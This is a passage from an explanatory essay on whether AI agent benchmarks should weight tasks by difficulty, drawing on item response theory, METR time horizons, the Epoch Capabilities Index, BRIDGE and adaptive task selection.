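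Estimating each task's discrimination requires results from many agents. ReplicationBench's October version had 107 tasks but only five models, far too few to estimate 107 discriminations. With so few models, an unweighted score is a sensible default, although it is strictly correct only if the discriminations are equal. *Estimating Racial and Ethnic Healthcare Quality Disparities Using Exploratory Item Response Theory* (2023) points out that the same condition applies to averages of pass/fail measures of medical care.

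### Do the complications restore a case for difficulty weights?

Neither model's assumptions hold for real benchmarks, because agents sometimes guess, some tasks give partial credit or share steps, and no agent has just one ability.

Guessing makes the case for difficulty weights weaker. If c is the chance of getting a task right by guessing, Birnbaum's best weight for a success is

a (P − c) / (P (1 − c))

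where P is the agent's total chance of success. The weight depends on the agent's ability as well as the task. Suppose a = 1 and c = 0.05, close to the rate at which models guessed ReplicationBench answers without running any code. For an agent with a 90% chance of solving an easy task properly, a success has a weight of 0.99. If the agent has only a 2% chance of solving a hard task properly, the weight is 0.29, because most of its successes on such tasks would be lucky guesses.

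Partial credit can justify giving some hard tasks more weight, but because they have more steps rather than because they are hard. In the standard extension of the Rasch model to partial credit, the sufficient statistic for ability is the total number of points, so a task worth eight points counts eight times as much as a task worth one. Many benchmarks instead convert each task's score to a number between 0 and 1 and average those, which discards the difference. On this argument, long tasks should count for more only if their steps provide separate evidence. A list of 38 requirements that all depend on one working program provides much less evidence than 38 separate tasks.

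When tasks depend on one another, each should usually count for less. If two tasks always succeed or fail together, the second adds no information about ability. To account for this, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family when it fits its success curves. A family of four similar tasks then has twice the weight of a single task, not four times. On ReplicationBench, this kind of correction would reduce the weight of the hardest paper, whose four tasks all involve the accuracy of one simulation program.

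There is a better case for difficulty weights when tasks test several distinct abilities. Suppose short tasks require only coding, while long ones also require an agent to plan and keep track of intermediate results. An average over mostly short tasks will then mainly measure coding, so someone interested in planning has good reason to count the long tasks more. However, the weights help only because the harder tasks happen to be the ones that require planning. Separate scores for coding and planning would measure both more directly.

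### Does reweighting change much in practice?

Psychologists studied this question long before anyone tested AI agents. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (Ree, Carretta and Earles, 1998) summarises a general theorem from Samuel Wilks's *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). If two people weight the same variables differently, their totals will usually correlate very highly, so the rank order hardly changes. Wang and Stanley concluded in 1970 that giving test items different weights could help substantially in theory but wasn't worth the trouble in practice.

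The size of the effect on agent benchmarks depends on how strongly results on different tasks correlate. The usual formula for the variance of a weighted sum, which Widaman and Revelle set out in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, leads to a simple expression. Suppose n tasks have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation r across agents. If m is the effective number of tasks under the chosen weights, then

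correlation between weighted and unweighted scores = √[(r + (1 − r)/n) / (r + (1 − r)/m)]

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated the average correlation between tasks on eight agent benchmarks. It ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Applying those values to a benchmark with ReplicationBench's 111 tasks and ratings, scored as one pool, gives these correlations:

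| Weight of a task | Effective number of tasks | r = 0.03 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rating, 1 to 9 | 90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Doubles with each level | 21 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Grows 2.5 times with each level | 13 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Mild weights therefore hardly matter, as the classical work predicts and as ReplicationBench's nearly unchanged rankings suggest. Steep weights, such as those based on human time, can matter a great deal when scores on different tasks correlate weakly. The classical result assumed tests with many similar questions, which may not describe a benchmark of varied research tasks.

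### Estimating the share of useful work

Someone deciding how much work to give an agent may care little about its underlying ability. For that decision, it makes sense to weight tasks by hours or economic value, because completing a ten-hour task saves more labour than completing a ten-minute one.

But a time-weighted score applies to real work only if the benchmark has the right mix of tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, and the benchmark has the same number of each. The time-weighted score is

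(1 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.50 + 16 × 0.20) / 21 = 0.29

Suppose a team spends 60% of its hours on one-hour tasks, 30% on four-hour tasks and 10% on 16-hour tasks. The agent could do 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 65% of this team's work. The correct weights are the shares of the team's time, so the easiest tasks count most.

Even these weights can't correct for differences between the benchmark's tasks and the team's tasks of the same length. Benchmark designers favour work that a program can mark, and Ndzomga describes benchmark tasks as a convenience sample, not a representative selection. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizons, and that choice often changes them by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the fall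 came from removing five machine-learning optimisation tasks, which the model is particularly good at. The lower figure might be the better guide for a company whose work involves little optimisation.

GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, comes closer to a sample of the economy. According to *BRIDGE*, its tasks cover 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed them to reflect real workflows. The marking is less certain, however, because no program can verify such open-ended work. *BRIDGE* used a language model as the judge instead.

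A time-weighted score also ignores the time lost to failures. Suppose an agent completes 5% of 16-hour tasks, and a person needs 1.6 hours to check each attempt. The agent saves an average of 0.8 hours per task, but checking takes twice that. Delegating these tasks would waste time, yet they would still add to the agent's score. An estimate of useful work should therefore subtract the time spent on checking and repairs, which may be greatest for the hardest tasks.

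### Detecting a capability level

Safety evaluators often need to know whether a model can do something specific, such as carry out a long cyberattack or complete a major AI research project without help. An average is the wrong kind of summary for this, because a model's results on easy tasks don't change whether it can do the hard one.

Suppose one agent completes every easy and medium task but no hard ones, while another completes 75% of the easy tasks, 50% of the medium and 30% of the hard. With equal numbers of tasks in each bin, the first agent scores 67% and the second 52%. Weighting easy, medium and hard tasks by 1, 2 and 3 narrows the gap to 50% and 44%. Both averages rank the second agent lower, even though only it can do any of the hard tasks. Steeper weights would eventually reverse the order, but reporting the hard tasks separately shows the difference without any need to choose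 weights.

The separate score needs enough tasks to be useful. If an agent fails all of eight independent hard tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 31% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). To bring that limit below 5%, the agent would have to fail all of 59 tasks. If the tasks are closely related, the same number of failures is weaker evidence of a low success rate.

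The tasks must also be near the difficulty that matters. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, compares a benchmark to an instrument with a limited range. Questions of about equal difficulty measure a narrow band of capability precisely, and varying the difficulty widens the range but makes the measurement at each level noisier. None of the tasks in METR's 228-task suite took a person longer than 30 hours. Success on the longest tasks may be a warning sign, but no weighting of the results can show whether an agent could finish a months-long project.

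Some dangers arise even if an agent succeeds only once in several attempts. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent's attempts at the same task usually have the same outcome, so the gain from retrying could be much smaller. An evaluator can check this by reporting both the agent's average success rate and the number of hard tasks it completed at least once.

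### Ways to use difficulty without difficulty weights

Difficulty estimates can also put results from different tests on one scale, express an agent's ability in terms of human time, or help to choose which tasks to run.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models rarely all take the same benchmarks, and a score of 60% on a hard one may reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by treating whole benchmarks like test questions:

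score = σ(α (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because comparing models depends on overlap between tests.

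The results broadly matched other evidence. GPT-5 had an estimated capability of 2.65, compared with 2.51 for o3 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that appeared in both datasets and tested it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. When they used scores from individual benchmarks instead, the median across 18 benchmarks was 62%. The difficulty estimates are less reliable for new benchmarks on which every model scores near zero, and Ho and colleagues think those estimates are probably too high.

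Epoch AI now publishes the estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version that also gives a 90% credible interval for each model. It compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Expected score | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
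| Model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, separates models near its difficulty more sharply than the machine-learning test WeirdML does, because its scores rise more steeply with capability. This slope plays the same role for a benchmark as discrimination does for a task. Information about capability grows with the square of the slope, so if the two benchmarks were equally noisy, a score near 50% on ARC-AGI would provide about seven times as much information as the same score on WeirdML.

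Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the method "difficulty-based task weighting". How much a score contributes depends on the benchmark's slope and noise, and on how close its difficulty is to the model's capability, so hard benchmarks don't get a fixed bonus. Harder benchmarks are more informative about a strong model, because it scores close to 100% on the easy ones, while easier benchmarks are more informative about a weak model.

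The index still assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on software problems and often worse on a test with images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post that adds human results, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single difficulty scale fits both groups. It rates each test-taker on four abilities instead of one.

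According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version of the index in safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview to track progress over time. A combined index suits that purpose because it can compare models whose abilities are too far apart for any single benchmark. It is less suited to detecting a particular dangerous skill because, as Epoch AI warns, a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

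#### Converting model difficulty into human time

An index value such as 150 has no meaning by itself. *BRIDGE*, released in February 2026, gives its scale a unit by linking it to human time. It fitted the two-parameter model to pass/fail results from METR's 170 original tasks and four other benchmarks. Only 51% of the possible combinations of AI model and task had a result, but the difficulty estimates were stable. When *BRIDGE* deleted 70% of those results at random, the new estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals.

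They then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks with the recorded human times. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. If a new task is two units harder for models than a task that takes people an hour, the predicted human time is 2.26² ≈ 5.1 hours.

On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the fastest human team's time, but R² was only 0.45. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 consistently overestimated the times when working from the task descriptions. The test left out tasks that no model solved because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably, though those tasks matter most at the frontier. Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, difficulty estimated from model performance can barely distinguish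 a two-minute task from a 30-minute one.

*BRIDGE* estimated from model results alone that the best models of 2025 had a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours and that horizons doubled about every six months, a rate close to METR's. It ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while the Epoch index at the time ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. The *BRIDGE* developers suspect that the rankings differ because the two methods use different sets of benchmarks. If they are right, the choice of benchmarks can change which model ranks first even when difficulty is estimated carefully, as it is in both methods.

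#### Running only tasks of middling difficulty

Running an agent on a full benchmark can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Under the Rasch model, the information a task provides about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This is largest when p is 50% and half as large when p is about 15% or 85%. In March 2026, Ndzomga therefore proposed testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed.

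Ndzomga tried this on results from eight benchmarks, choosing the tasks without using the agents to be ranked. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. SciCode, a set of scientific coding problems, had only four suitable tasks out of 65, so the method didn't work there. The table compares the resulting rankings with those from the full benchmarks, using the same number of tasks for every selection method. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order.

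| Tasks used | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|
| Middling pass rates | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Even spread of difficulties | 0.88 |
| Chosen step by step to predict scores | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

The hardest tasks did worst because nearly every agent failed them. The easiest tasks did well partly because, on benchmarks where most tasks were hard, they were often the same tasks as the medium-difficulty ones.

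The comparison favours some methods because it judges them against the full benchmark's unweighted average. Tasks that almost no agent completes can barely affect that average, so the comparison doesn't show whether those tasks identify the agents that will do best on harder work. Ndzomga also advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability, and recommends rerunning the full benchmark after a large improvement in agents' abilities.

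Past pass rates can also be a poor guide to which tasks best measure a very strong agent. Suppose a typical earlier agent had a 50% chance of passing one task and a 10% chance of passing another, and a new agent has a 90% chance on the first. Under the Rasch model, the new agent has a 50% chance on the second task, so that task provides 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 2.8 times as much information about its ability as the first. To compare the strongest agents precisely, a designer should add more hard tasks like the second but still weight all tasks equally in the score.
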